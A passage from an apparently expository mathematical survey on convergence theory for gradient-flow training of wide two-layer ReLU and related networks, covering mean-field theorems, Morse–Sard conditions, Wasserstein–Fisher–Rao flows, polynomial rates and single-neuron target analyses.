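Besides the conditions on the initial weights from the previous section, Wojtowytsch makes assumptions about the loss and the data:

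- The loss is convex in the network's output and has a continuous, bounded derivative. One example is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. A second version of the theorem allows the square loss if the inputs and target values are bounded.
- The data satisfy the previous section's condition on small rotations of a hyperplane, with a change at most proportional to the rotation. For inputs in d dimensions, a bounded density that falls faster than |x|^(−(d+2)) is sufficient, and so is a uniform distribution on a sphere.
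- The limits of the potential satisfy the Morse–Sard condition.

The second assumption excludes finite samples, so the theorem is about the population risk and not the training error. It also excludes data that lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. Wojtowytsch expects similar behaviour if each data point is replaced by a small, smooth cloud, but the limit in which the clouds shrink to points remains open.

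### The Morse–Sard condition

To keep neurons inside the cone C, the proof needs a level c for which g has nonzero slope along the sphere everywhere on the edge of C. At a point of zero slope, even a tiny difference between V and g could push neurons out. The Morse–Sard condition requires that almost every level of g on the sphere has no such points.

The classical Morse–Sard theorem guarantees this for functions that are smooth enough. On a surface of dimension n, about n derivatives suffice. It can fail for less smooth functions. In 1935, Whitney constructed a function on the plane that has a continuous gradient but is not constant on a connected set where that gradient is zero.

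The potential is linear in a, so it has the form V = a·h(w, b), and the question reduces to the function h on the unit sphere of pairs (w, b). This sphere has dimension d for d-dimensional inputs. Under the assumption on the data, the gradient of h changes at most in proportion to distance. This is slightly weaker than having two continuous derivatives but just enough for d = 2, so Wojtowytsch proves the condition in that case. The proof requires the loss to have a bounded derivative. For the square loss, one would also have to show that the residual stays bounded throughout training, and the theorem does not establish this.

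Wojtowytsch suggests that the condition may fail for inputs of dimension eight or higher, because the function h is similar in structure to a Barron function. Barron functions are the functions that an infinitely wide two-layer network represents with a finite second moment. In seven dimensions, any function with five continuous derivatives is a Barron function, but the Morse–Sard theorem needs about seven derivatives, so some Barron functions in seven or more dimensions violate the Morse–Sard property. No one has exhibited a training problem whose potential violates the condition.

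Chizat and Bach, who need a similar condition, consider it unimportant in practice because the known counterexamples are artificial. Wojtowytsch expects the condition to fail in some cases of interest. Even then, only this step of the proof would fail, and the conclusion could still be true.

The condition is easier to check for finite samples, because the potential is then a finite sum of ReLU-like pieces and a later version of the Morse–Sard theorem covers such sums. But Wojtowytsch's theorem does not apply to finite samples, because they violate its assumption on the data.

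Even without the Morse–Sard condition or omni-directional initial weights, the risk reaches its minimum if and only if the potential tends to zero. The stronger theorem, which assumes both, adds that the potential cannot converge to anything other than zero.

### Nobody has shown that the limit exists

The theorem does not establish whether the potential converges. Wojtowytsch calls the uniqueness of its limit one of the most relevant open questions in theoretical machine learning. Bach and Chizat write that they cannot show that the flow always converges.

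Energy dissipation alone does not prove that the network settles. The integral of the neurons' mean squared speed over all time is at most R(0), but the distance they travel can still be infinite. For example, if the speed falls like 1/t, the integral of its square is finite, but the distance grows like log t. In 2005, Absil, Mahony and Andrews described a smooth function on the plane whose gradient flow stays in a bounded region, slows down and never converges. Chizat and Bach cite this example and consider such behaviour unexpected and in some sense adversarial, but they could not rule it out under interesting assumptions.

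A wide network could fail to reach the target only in something like the following way. The potential is negative in some cone, and the neurons there begin to grow, but before they have grown much, the potential becomes negative somewhere else instead. If this repeats forever, no group of neurons grows exponentially for long, and the risk can level off above its minimum. It is not known whether any target and data distribution produce this.

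Summaries of the theorem sometimes overstate it. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) states that, if the initial distribution has a density, every convergent limit point of the flow is a global minimiser, but the example with the target |x| shows that a density is not enough. If the initial neurons have any density on the region w > |a|, they learn the right half of the target and converge, but w never becomes negative, so the risk stays at or above 1/12. The theorem also requires the whole flow to converge, so "limit point" overstates the result if it includes limits along a sequence of times.

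With the logistic loss, the weights can grow forever even when training succeeds. The 2018 theorem therefore does not apply, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* studies a rescaled parameter distribution instead. Its main theorem also assumes convergence, and proving that assumption is left as an open problem.

One way to restrict the possible resting points is to add noise to the motion of the neurons. Fernández-Real and Figalli explain that this amounts to adding an entropy term, τ times the integral of π log π, to the objective. Noise spreads probability over the whole parameter space, so no region stays empty. If π* is a stationary distribution of the noisy flow, the objective at any other distribution π exceeds its value at π* by

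½E[(f_π − f_π*)²] + τ·D(π, π*),

where D is the relative entropy, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The noisy flow thus has at most one stationary distribution, and it is the global minimum. However, it minimises the objective with the entropy term and generally does not match the target exactly.

### No rate follows

Even if the potential converges, the theorem does not bound the training time. For cases where the risk does reach its minimum, Wojtowytsch lists as open whether the risk falls at a definite rate, whether the second moment stays bounded, and whether the parameter distribution converges.

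A rate would follow from an inequality of the Łojasiewicz type, such as

∫ |∇V|² dπ ≥ c·R^(1+1/p).

In the example with the target |x|, the left-hand side equals ⅔uR. At the start of training, u equals p₀, the fraction of neurons that point left, so the constant c would have to shrink with p₀. The network needs a time of about 3·log(1/p₀) to supply half the missing output. This time has no upper limit, because an omni-directional distribution guarantees only that p₀ is positive. Fernández-Real and Figalli consider such an inequality the natural way to obtain a convergence rate, at least near the minimum, but think it is far from easy to prove.

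### Other activations and attention layers

The exponential growth of neurons relied on the exact scaling V(λθ) = λ²V(θ), which most activations lack. Petit and colleagues replace this scaling with a more general idea, the escape region. Let μ be a parameter distribution that does not minimise the risk. An escape region for μ is a set of parameters such that every neuron starting in it keeps its potential below some −η < 0 as long as π stays within a small Wasserstein distance of μ.

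Because the potential is linear in the output weight, d(a²)/dt = −2V. Inside an escape region, a² therefore grows by at least 2η per unit of time. The region contains an open set, and Petit and colleagues assume that the initial distribution gives every open set positive probability. Some fraction of the neurons is therefore always in the region, so the average of a² grows without bound. This is impossible if π converges to μ in Wasserstein distance, because the second moment would then converge too.

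The hard part is finding an escape region for every non-optimal μ. The paper has three constructions, which apply to different activations. As before, V = a·h(w, b), where a and h are vectors if the network has several outputs.

| Type of activation | Examples | Where the escaping neurons lie | Condition left as an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, one output | sigmoid, tanh, softsign | large a, with h of the opposite sign | h has a suitable level without points of zero slope |
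| Close to linear on each side, with different slopes, at large inputs | GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU, softplus | all weights large and of comparable size | the same for the potential at very large weights |
| Smooth, at most linear growth | sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, softplus | large a, with (w, b) near a peak of \|h\|² | \|h\|² has a peak that curves downwards in every direction |

GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of ReLU and are common in large language models. ReLU is not in the table because all three constructions need an activation whose slope changes continuously. In the first construction, the gradient with respect to w and b can approach zero at large weights. The original proof by Chizat and Bach did not handle this properly, and Petit and colleagues give a corrected proof that adds a condition. Their second construction requires the data distribution to have a density. The third also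 works for finite samples, but only if the peak exists for every non-optimal μ, which they do not verify.

The initial distribution may be Gaussian, as is usual in practice, whereas the 2018 theorem required the initial weights to lie in a bounded region. Petit and colleagues do not expect that the distribution must give every open set positive probability. For the activations in the second row, they think a condition on directions at large weights should be enough.

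The same method applies to an attention layer, a basic component of the transformers used in language models. Each of the layer's many heads scores the tokens of a text against the last token, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, averages the tokens with these weights and multiplies the result by a value matrix. The output is linear in the value matrix, which corresponds to a. The matrix that determines the scores corresponds to w and b, and the number of heads corresponds to the width.

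For tokens that are single numbers, Petit and colleagues need only a level of h without points of zero slope. For tokens that are vectors, as in real transformers, they need the peak condition from the last row of the table. They study one layer without the other components of a transformer, and they train the score matrix directly. In practice, the score matrix is a product of two trained matrices, and their assumptions need not hold then.

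All of these theorems assume that the parameter distribution converges in Wasserstein distance, and no published proof appears to remove this assumption for general targets. Petit and colleagues mention a principle by Carrillo, Gvalani and Wu (2023) that gives conditions under which a Wasserstein gradient flow approaches the set of its stationary points. Whether it can be applied to neural networks remains open, and stationary points need not be minima. Convergence theorems without the assumption exist mainly for networks that start close to the target. In the mean-field regime, these theorems covered only targets made of finitely many neurons until 2026, when Chizat and colleagues proved the first result, to their knowledge, for targets spread over a continuum of neurons.

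## A proved polynomial rate near the target

In March 2026, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved that the population risk of infinitely wide ReLU networks in the mean-field regime falls at least as fast as an explicit power of time. The proof does not assume that training converges, but it requires that the network start close to the target, that its output weights all be positive, and that its neurons point in every direction with a smooth density.

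### Training as matching two distributions

Suppose the target is itself the output of an infinitely wide network with parameter distribution π*. The residual of a network π is then the integral of φ(θ; x) against the difference π − π*, and squaring it gives

R(π) = ½ ∬ K(θ, θ′) d(π − π*)(θ) d(π − π*)(θ′), where K(θ, θ′) = E[φ(θ; x) φ(θ′; x)].

The risk is therefore half the squared maximum mean discrepancy, also called the kernel mean discrepancy, between two distributions of neurons. Fernández-Real and Figalli use the same kernel for general targets, where the target appears in a separate term that is linear in π.

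The potential V(θ) is the integral of K(θ, θ′) against π − π*, and neurons move downhill on V. K is large for two neurons with similar directions and the same output sign, so such neurons repel each other and are attracted to the neurons of the target. K compares two neurons by averaging over inputs, unlike the kernel of the fixed-kernel regime, which compares two inputs by averaging over neurons.

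### Neurons that move and change weight

Let the inputs be uniform on the unit sphere S^d in d + 1 dimensions, and leave out the biases. Gradient flow conserves |w|² − a², so a neuron that starts with |a| = |w| keeps this balance. If a is positive, it outputs a²·max(u·x, 0), where u = w/|w| is its direction. We can therefore describe the neuron by a point u on the sphere and a mass a², and the whole network by the distribution μ of mass over directions:

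f(x) = ∫ max(u·x, 0) dμ(u).

Training moves u downhill on V along the sphere and changes the mass at the relative rate −2V(u), so

∂μ/∂t = div(μ∇V) − 2Vμ.

(The paper prints 4 instead of 2, which affects only constants.) This is a Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao gradient flow. The Wasserstein part of the underlying distance measures how far mass travels, and the Fisher–Rao part measures how much mass appears or disappears in place. The mass in a direction grows only because the weights of the neurons there grow, and no neurons are created. Without the Fisher–Rao part, the total mass would stay constant, and the network could not match a target with a different total mass.

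A balanced neuron never changes the sign of its output weight, so if all output weights start positive, they stay positive. This keeps the total mass bounded, because too much mass would make the output too large everywhere, and the flow would then reduce the mass. The theorem does not cover networks with output weights of both signs, where large positive and negative masses can cancel.

The kernel also misses components of odd degree 3, 5, 7 and so on, because a network without biases cannot represent them, as in the fixed-kernel regime. Two different distributions μ can therefore produce the same function. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues avoid this by requiring μ to have the same density at u and −u. The flow preserves this symmetry, and all the functions involved are then even (f(x) = f(−x)).

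A network of positive neurons can represent any sufficiently smooth even function g once a large enough constant S is added to it. The constant can be large. For inputs in the plane and g = cos kψ, where ψ is the angle and k is even, the required density of mass over angles is

S/2 ± ½(k² − 1) cos kψ.

It is positive only if S exceeds k² − 1, which is 3 for k = 2 and 399 for k = 20.

### Sobolev norms and the ReLU kernel

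Let ν be the target's distribution of mass, and let σ = μ − ν be the difference that training has to remove. Like a sound, σ splits into waves of different frequencies k, which on a sphere are the spherical harmonics of degree k. If σₖ is the size of the part with frequency k, the Sobolev norm of order q is

|σ|_q = (Σ k^(2q) σₖ²)^(1/2), with the sum running over k ≥ 1.

The norm of order 0 is a function's root-mean-square size, and the norm of order 1 is roughly its root-mean-square slope. A function with a finite norm of order γ has γ square-integrable derivatives. A norm of negative order gives rapid oscillations less weight than slow ones. For example, the squared norm of order −2 is 10,000 times smaller for a wave of frequency 10 than for a wave of the same height and frequency 1.

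For two neurons of mass 1 at angle ψ, the ReLU kernel is proportional to

sin ψ + (π − ψ)cos ψ = π − (π/2)ψ² + ψ³/3 + …

The cubic term makes the kernel slightly rough at ψ = 0, because ψ is a distance and |ψ|³ has a jump in its third derivative. On a d-dimensional surface, a term |ψ|^j with odd j makes the eigenvalues fall like k^(−(d+j)). In the fixed-kernel regime j was 1. Here it is 3, so the eigenvalues for even k fall like k^(−(d+3)). Up to constant factors, the risk is therefore

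(difference in total mass)² + |σ|²₋ₛ, with s = (d + 3)/2.

On the circle, where d = 1, the eigenvalues are exactly 4/(k² − 1)² for even k, in agreement with s = 2.

### Why the error follows a power law

The part of σ with frequency k contributes about k^(−2s)σₖ² to the risk. The corresponding part of the potential has size k^(−2s)σₖ, and taking the gradient multiplies it by k. If the density of μ is at least α everywhere, the risk therefore falls at a speed of at least α times

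Σ k^(2−4s) σₖ², which is |σ|²₁₋₂ₛ.

For s = 1, the orders 1 − 2s and −s are both −1, so the risk falls at a speed proportional to itself and decays exponentially. For larger s, the speed depends on a weaker norm than the one that measures the error. A wave of frequency k then decays at a rate of order k^(−2(s−1)), so fine differences between μ and ν disappear slowly.

How long depends on how much σ oscillates. By time t, training has removed the frequencies up to about N = t^(1/(2(s−1))). If |σ|ᵧ stays bounded for some smoothness γ, the remaining frequencies contribute at most order N^(−2(s+γ)) to the risk, which is

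t^(−(s+γ)/(s−1)).

The proof replaces this heuristic with the interpolation inequality

|σ|₋ₛ ≤ |σ|₁₋₂ₛ^(1−θ) · |σ|ᵧ^θ, where θ = (s − 1)/(γ + 2s − 1).

This interpolation inequality follows from Hölder's inequality. It implies that a smooth σ cannot be large in the norm that measures the error and very small in the norm that measures the speed. As long as |σ|ᵧ is bounded and the density of μ stays above a positive constant, the risk satisfies R′ ≤ −c·R^(1+1/p) with p = (s + γ)/(s − 1), the same exponent as in the heuristic.

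No better exponent holds for all initial conditions of the same smoothness, at least in the linearised equation around a uniform target. A single wave of frequency k and height k^(−γ) has |σ|ᵧ of about 1 and contributes about k^(−2(s+γ)) to the risk. This contribution hardly changes until time t = k^(2(s−1)), when the risk is still of order t^(−(s+γ)/(s−1)).

Chizat, Colombo and colleagues first do this analysis on a torus, a box with opposite sides joined. For s = 1, where neurons interact like electric charges, |σ|²₋₁ decays at least as fast as e^(−2αt) if the initial and target densities are bounded and at least α. The initial density doesn't need to be close to the target, because the density along a neuron's path obeys dμ/dt = −μ(μ − ν) and so stays within the range spanned by the two densities. Convergence is exponential even if the initial density vanishes in places, as long as the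 target density is bounded away from zero. ReLU networks have s ≥ 2, and the density can then leave this range.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

The theorem assumes that d is odd and that γ is a whole number of at least s − 1. The initial density must have γ square-integrable derivatives and the target density γ + 1. Both must be even and at least some α > 0 everywhere. Then there are constants δ and C such that, if R(0) ≤ δ, the risk satisfies

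R(t) ≤ R(0)·(1 + t/C)^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)) for all t.

The paper expects the restriction to odd d to be unnecessary and imposes it only so that all derivatives have integer order.

A corollary restates the result for the target function f*. If f* has β ≥ d + 3 derivatives, the exponent is (β − 1)/(s − 1). For inputs in two dimensions, d = 1 and s = 2, so a target with six derivatives gives a rate of t^(−5). Late in training, reducing the risk by another factor of 100 multiplies the training time by about 2.5. For inputs in four dimensions, d = 3 and s = 3, so the same smoothness gives a rate of t^(−2.5), and each such reduction multiplies the time by about 6.3.

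| Input dimension | s | Fewest derivatives allowed | Rate with the fewest | Rate with 12 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | t^(−3) | t^(−11) |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | t^(−2.5) | t^(−5.5) |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | t^(−2.2) | t^(−2.2) |

The exponent always exceeds 2, but only because the theorem demands more smoothness in higher dimensions. (For risks that decay more slowly than t^(−2), Glasgow and Bruna leave the transfer from infinite to finite width open.)

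"Close to the target" means that the risk itself is below a threshold δ, which depends on the dimension, the lower bound α and the smoothness of both densities. The paper does not compute δ. A uniform distribution of neurons that outputs the constant S is close enough to the target g + S if g is small, but may not be if g is larger.

Wojtowytsch's conditional theorem doesn't show that training from further away eventually reaches such a starting point. It requires an omni-directional start, which balanced neurons do not provide. Even if the risk becomes small, the density may by then be rough or almost zero in places.

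### Keeping the density smooth and positive

The interpolation argument works only while the density of μ stays positive and smooth, and the flow could destroy both by stretching or compressing the population of neurons. Stretching depends on how much the velocity differs between neighbouring directions. Let G(t) be the largest derivative of the velocity at time t. The minimum density stays at or above e^(−C∫G dt) times its initial value, and the smoothness norm grows at a relative rate of at most order G, apart from terms that vanish with the risk.

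While the risk decays at the promised rate, interpolation shows that G falls at least as fast as

t^(−1−η/(4(s−1))), where η = γ − d/2.

The integral of G over all time is therefore finite if γ exceeds d/2. This is why the theorem needs more smoothness in higher dimensions.

The proof avoids circularity as Du and colleagues' proof does, by considering the first time at which the lowest density has halved or the squared smoothness norm has doubled. Until then the risk decays, which bounds the integral of G by a constant times R(0)^(η/(4(γ+s))). If R(0) is small enough, this integral is too small to halve the density or double the norm, so no such time exists.

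The exponent of R(0) can be very small. For inputs in the plane and γ = 1, it is 1/24, so halving the bound on the stretching requires an initial risk about 17 million times smaller. With γ = 3, which corresponds to a target function with six derivatives, the exponent is 1/8, and an initial risk 256 times smaller is enough.

### The same exponent as with fixed neurons

Letting the neurons move does not improve the exponent near such a target. For inputs in D = d + 1 dimensions, s − 1 = D/2, so the guaranteed rate is t^(−2(β−1)/D). The fixed-kernel regime gave t^(−2β/D) for a target with β derivatives. The small difference is technical. According to a remark in the paper, the target density needs only slightly more than γ derivatives, which brings the two exponents arbitrarily close together.

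The reason is that the residual follows dr/dt = −Ar in both regimes, where the operator A depends on the current distribution of neurons. Close to a target whose density is smooth and positive, that distribution barely changes, so A is almost constant. For inputs in the plane and a target whose neurons are spread evenly with total mass 1, the linearised flow reduces the component of even degree k at the rate

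(k² + 2)/(π²(k² − 1)²).

With fixed neurons and fixed output weights, the corresponding eigenvalue was (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²). The additional 1 comes from training the output weights and hardly matters for large k. Moving neurons may still help early in training, before the network is close to the target. It may also help for targets made of a few neurons, which the theorem excludes because they have no density.

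### Experiments on the circle

Chizat, Colombo and colleagues tested their rates for d = 1. In the ReLU experiment, they trained an 800-neuron network to match the output of another 800-neuron network, whose neuron directions approximated a density of chosen smoothness. They used gradient descent on the population risk, starting from evenly spread neurons. Training converged in every run, including those with starting points that the local theorem does not cover.

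The risk decayed slightly faster than the theorem guarantees. For a target density with γ derivatives and a uniform start, the theorem gives an exponent of γ + 1 on the circle, while the weaker smoothness condition in the remark allows almost γ + 2. In d dimensions the two exponents differ by 2/(d + 1), which shrinks as d grows.

They also compared the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao flow with a flow that moves neurons but keeps their masses fixed. Letting the masses change made the risk fall slightly faster at first but made little difference later. The comparison was possible because the initial and target distributions had the same total mass.

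In a separate simulation of the densities with s = 2, the predicted exponent appeared tight when the initial density was the limiting factor, meaning the target had at least two more derivatives. Fine oscillations appeared during training, and the density left the range that it can never leave when s = 1. These runs also converged from every initial density tested. For s = 1, smoothness did not affect the exponential rate, but the decay was no longer exponential when the target density was zero in some places.

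### Is closeness necessary?

These experiments leave open whether the closeness condition reflects a real obstacle. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues take Safran and Shamir's 2018 examples of finite ReLU networks with strict local minima as a sign that some such condition may be needed for a clean rate when s > 1. For s = 1, a theorem of electrostatics rules out stable resting points of this kind for point charges.

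Rosenzweig, Slepčev and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein gradient flows of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with energy kernels*, studied the related kernels −|z|^q with 0 < q < 2. The cubic term of the ReLU kernel would correspond to q = 3, so their results do not cover it directly. They construct saddle points where finitely many particles come to rest away from the best configuration. They also prove that no single decay rate holds for all starts on all of d-dimensional space, because a population at distance R from the target needs a time of order R^(2−q) to reach it. Neuron directions lie on a sphere, so they cannot be arbitrarily far apart. *The nonlocal attraction-repulsion transport equation with power kernels* (2026) also notes that the torus method does not carry over to the whole space.

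Even if we exclude starting points far from the target, the inequality |∇R|² ≥ cR does not hold globally. Rosenzweig and colleagues show this on the torus using rapidly oscillating differences from the target, which decay very slowly relative to their contribution to the risk. This rules out using such an inequality to prove a uniform exponential rate, but a global polynomial rate remains possible.

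In *Sharp Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Spectrally Nonnegative Interaction Energies*, Lin and Rigollet (2026) proved a global polynomial rate for a mass-preserving flow with a uniform target. The ReLU kernel on the sphere satisfies their assumptions, so the result covers a network that keeps |a| = |w| = 1 fixed and trains only the directions of its neurons. The target function is the constant that evenly spread neurons produce. The initial density u may vanish on most of the sphere, as long as the integral of u^p is finite for some p > 1.

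Their proof uses the entropy ∫ u log u instead of the smoothness of u. Here u is the density relative to the uniform distribution, so the entropy is never negative. Along the flow it decreases at a speed of at least 2λ₁R, where λ₁ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sphere's Laplace operator, which is d for the unit sphere S^d. The integral of R over all time is therefore at most the initial entropy divided by 2d. Since R never rises, it follows that

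R(t) ≤ (initial entropy)/(2dt).

Because the integral is finite, R falls faster than 1/t. For neurons spread evenly over half of all directions, the initial entropy is log 2, or about 0.69.

This argument needs no lower bound on the density, because how fast the entropy falls does not depend on how many neurons are in each region. It does need the target to be uniform, since any other target adds a term that can have either sign. The term −2Vμ, which changes the neurons' mass, can also either raise or lower the entropy, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary training of both layers.

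The rate cannot be improved much for this whole class of kernels. For any ε > 0, Lin and Rigollet construct a kernel on the torus and a starting point for which the error decays as t^(−1−ε), up to constant factors. This fits the interpolation formula, which for γ = 0 gives the exponent s/(s − 1), approaching 1 from above as s grows.

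## Simple targets whose rate is known

The theorem of Chizat, Colombo and colleagues requires a target whose neurons point in every direction. For a few much simpler targets, such as a single neuron, a linear function or a constant, mathematicians can follow training from its start to zero error. For a single-neuron target with standard Gaussian inputs, the population risk falls exponentially if the trained network has one neuron and like t^(−3) if it has more.

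### Why a second neuron flattens the loss

Xu and Du train a network to match the target max(v·x, 0). The network is f(x) = Σ max(wᵢ·x, 0), with no biases and every output weight equal to 1. If it has a single neuron whose weight vector w is close to v, the risk is about ¼|w − v|² and decays like e^(−t) under gradient flow.

Now take two neurons, w₁ and w₂, that lie at the same small angle θ on opposite sides of v and add up to v. On inputs where both are active, the output is w₁·x + w₂·x = v·x, which equals the target. Where both are inactive, the output and the target are both zero. Errors occur only on inputs that activate exactly one neuron. These make up a share 2θ/π of all inputs, and the error on them is of order θ, so the risk is of order θ³. A single neuron at angle θ to v has errors throughout its active half-space, so its risk is of order θ².

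If v has length 1 and the angle is 10 degrees, the pair's risk is 0.00029 and the risk of a single neuron of length 1 is 0.0073. At 1 degree, the pair's risk is about 270 times smaller than the single neuron's. Because the pair's risk is so flat near zero, its gradient is weak there.

Let λ be the distance of each neuron in the pair from the line through v. Under gradient flow the two neurons stay symmetric and keep adding up to v, while λ follows

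dλ/dt = −λ·arctan(2λ)/π ≈ −(2/π)λ².

Late in training, λ is about π/(2t) and the risk is about 4λ³/(3π), or 1.64/t³. The risk falls by a factor of 1,000 between t = 100 and t = 1,000. For a single neuron near the target, it falls by the same factor in about seven units of time.

The exponent 3 comes from the kink in ReLU. With a smooth activation, the errors of the two neurons cancel to first order on all inputs, which leaves an error of order θ² and a risk of order θ⁴. The risk then decays at a rate of t^(−2). Xu and Du report that Richert and colleagues observed this rate in 2022 in experiments with the error function as activation.

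### The upper bound from random weights

Xu and Du analyze neurons that start at random rather than as a symmetric pair, and divide training into three phases. In the first, the initial weights are so small that the output is almost zero at first, and each neuron turns towards v almost independently of the others. In the second, all neurons point nearly along v, and their combined length approaches |v| exponentially. The third begins with the combined length close to |v| and small angles remaining between the neurons and v, and the power-law decay occurs in this phase.

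The main step there is a lower bound of order L^(2/3) on the gradient. The proof compares the current weights wᵢ with the weights wᵢ* of a nearby perfect fit, in which each neuron is a multiple of v and keeps its current share of the total length. The sum of ∇ᵢL·(wᵢ − wᵢ*) over all neurons is at least L, and the distance between the two sets of weights is at most of order L^(1/3), just as λ is of order L^(1/3) for the pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |∇L| is then at least of order L/L^(1/3) = L^(2/3). The earlier proof used an arbitrary perfect fit, which could be a fixed distance away, so it gave a bound of only order L.

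The sharper bound also keeps the neurons away from zero, where the gradient is not smooth. With L of order t^(−3), the neurons' speed falls like t^(−2), so they travel only a short distance during the whole third phase. If L fell only like t^(−1), their speed could be of order t^(−1) and the distance could grow without limit.

The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the input dimension d is at least a constant times log(m/δ) and the step size η is small enough. The risk is at most of order m⁴|v|²/(ηT)³ at T steps after an initial period of about log(m)/(mη) steps.

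It also requires the typical length of an initial neuron to be at most of order m^(−4226)·|v|. For two neurons, the factor m^(−4226) is about 10^(−1272), far below the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic, which is about 10^(−324). The exponent is so large because the later phases require angles of about m^(−84.5) at the end of the first phase, while the proof's bound on sin²(θ/2) shrinks only like (time/initial length)^(−1/24). Reaching an angle ε therefore requires initial weights of order ε⁴⁸, before further factors. A better bound on how fast neurons turn would relax this condition considerably.

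### Why random weights cannot do better

Gradient descent converges exponentially from some starting points. If all m neurons start equal, they behave like one neuron trained m times as fast. If they all start as positive multiples of v, only their total length has to change. A proof of a lower bound for random initial weights must show that training does not drift towards such configurations.

Let zᵢ be the part of wᵢ orthogonal to v. Xu and Du use the potential function

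Z = Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ|, with the sum running over all pairs of neurons,

which is zero in both of the fast cases and always zero for a single neuron. The largest part of each neuron's gradient is ½(Σwⱼ − v). This part is the same for every neuron, so it shifts them all together and leaves Z unchanged. The rest has size at most of order θ², where θ is now the largest angle between a neuron and v. If Z is at least proportional to θ, then

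dZ/dt ≥ −C·Z²

for some constant C, so 1/Z grows at most linearly and Z falls no faster than 1/t. The risk is at least of order Z³, and hence of order t^(−3).

Z could be much smaller than θ only if all neurons leaned to the same side of v by similar amounts. Training pushes the neurons away from this arrangement because they must add up to v, so their sideways parts must nearly cancel. Xu and Du prove that gradient flow increases the largest angle between two of the vectors zᵢ whenever that angle is below 90 degrees. As long as no zᵢ vanishes, the angle never falls below a third of its initial value. They treat the case of a vanishing zᵢ separately.

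The two bounds determine the exponent for every width m of at least two, but not the constant factor. The upper bound grows like m⁴ and the lower bound shrinks like m^(−17), so the theorems do not establish whether a network with ten neurons converges more slowly than one with two.

Xu and Du's experiment used far larger weights than the theorem allows, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per entry, |v| = 1 and step size 0.05. The loss fell much more slowly at every width above one. They plotted log L divided by log(ηT), which approaches −3 very slowly. The slow approach comes from the choice of ratio, since even if L were exactly 10/t³, the ratio would not come within 0.1 of −3 until t = 10¹⁰.

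The slow decay also depends on the constant step size. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (2024) obtains a nearly exponential rate on the same problem by mixing many short steps with occasional long ones. The long steps use the Polyak step size, which is the loss divided by the squared gradient norm. For the symmetric pair this is about π/(6λ), and each long step moves the neurons a third of the way to the fit and cuts the risk by about 70 per cent. At λ = 0.01 the long step size is about 52. Any step size above 2 is unstable for the sum of the two neurons, so the short steps between long ones have to correct the sum.

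### The same neuron on a finite sample

Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, proved that the training error decays exponentially for a one-neuron target at any width. They train both layers on a finite sample that spans the input space, starting from very small weights, with each neuron's output weight a and input weight vector w equal in size (|a| = |w|). Every training input lies within 45 degrees of the target neuron's weight vector v, so the inputs are correlated, unlike the nearly orthogonal inputs in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*.

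Early in training, neurons with negative output weights turn away from the data until they are inactive on every input. Neurons with positive output weights gather around one direction and become active on every input. The network then computes q·x on the whole sample, where q = Σ aᵢwᵢ, and training resembles fitting a linear model. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the positive neurons stay close in direction while q grows and turns towards v. Once q has grown enough, |∇L|² is at least a constant times L, so the loss decays exponentially. The guaranteed rate depends on the data and the unscaled starting directions, but not on the scale of the initial weights.

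This is consistent with Xu and Du, whose slow decay comes from inputs near the hyperplane v·x = 0, where an input can activate one neuron but not another with a slightly different direction. Chistikov and colleagues' sample contains no input within 45 degrees of that hyperplane, so small differences between neurons affect the training error only through q. For any fixed initial scale, some angles between the neurons generally remain, and they vanish only as that scale goes to zero. The network can therefore fit the sample perfectly and still have a small error on inputs near the hyperplane.

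Even for Gaussian inputs, the training error on a finite sample should eventually stop following the t^(−3) law. In the symmetric-pair example, a fraction of about 2/t of the inputs activates exactly one neuron. With 1,000 inputs, about one such input is left at t = 2,000, when the risk is about 2 × 10^(−10). Once none is left, the remaining problem is linear and the training error should decay exponentially. This rough estimate suggests that the power law describes the population risk and an intermediate stage of training on a sample.

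Chistikov and colleagues need only one neuron to start with a positive output weight and be active on at least one input. In a network of m neurons, this happens with probability at least 1 − (¾)^m. The initial scale must be exponentially small in the number of inputs, but the time to leave the neighbourhood of zero grows only logarithmically in the inverse of that scale. Their experiments used 200 neurons, scales down to about 10^(−8) and samples at angles near 45 degrees to v, some larger. The largest remaining angle between active neurons was smaller when the initial scale was smaller, and the training loss in a 16-dimensional example fell exponentially.

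### Linear targets

Representing a linear function v·x takes two ReLU neurons, because z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0). *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) trains both layers of a network with exactly two neurons, using a Gaussian sample whose size is a constant multiple of the dimension d.

Their network can get stuck when both neurons point along v. For example, if a₁w₁ = 2v and the second neuron subtracts max(v·x, 0), the output matches the target where v·x is positive and is zero elsewhere. Neither neuron is active where v·x is negative, and the population risk stays at half of what it would be if the network always output zero. There is a continuum of such points, and the loss has no direction of negative curvature at any of them, so the usual arguments that gradient descent escapes saddle points do not apply.

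Tinaz and colleagues avoid these points by giving the two initial output weights opposite signs. With probability at least 1 − Ce^(−cd), for constants C and c, the neurons then align with v and −v, grow, and converge exponentially to the exact fit. The initial weights need only be smaller than a fixed fraction of √|v|, a far milder condition than Xu and Du's. In their experiments, training failed only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time if the signs are random.

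The theorem does not cover networks with three or more neurons. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that from width three on, no constant c > 0 makes |∇L|² ≥ cL hold throughout a neighbourhood of the two-neuron solution. A likely reason, as in Xu and Du's problem, is that two neurons can now share the direction v and tilt away from each other. This result rules out the simplest way to prove an exponential rate, but it does not prove that training is slow.

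A width-four network can also fit the target perfectly with no neuron pointing along v. Two pairs of neurons, ±u₁ and ±u₂, represent u₁·x and u₂·x, which add up to v·x if u₁ + u₂ = v. Tinaz and colleagues' four-neuron experiment ended at such a fit, in which the neurons with positive output weights added up to v.

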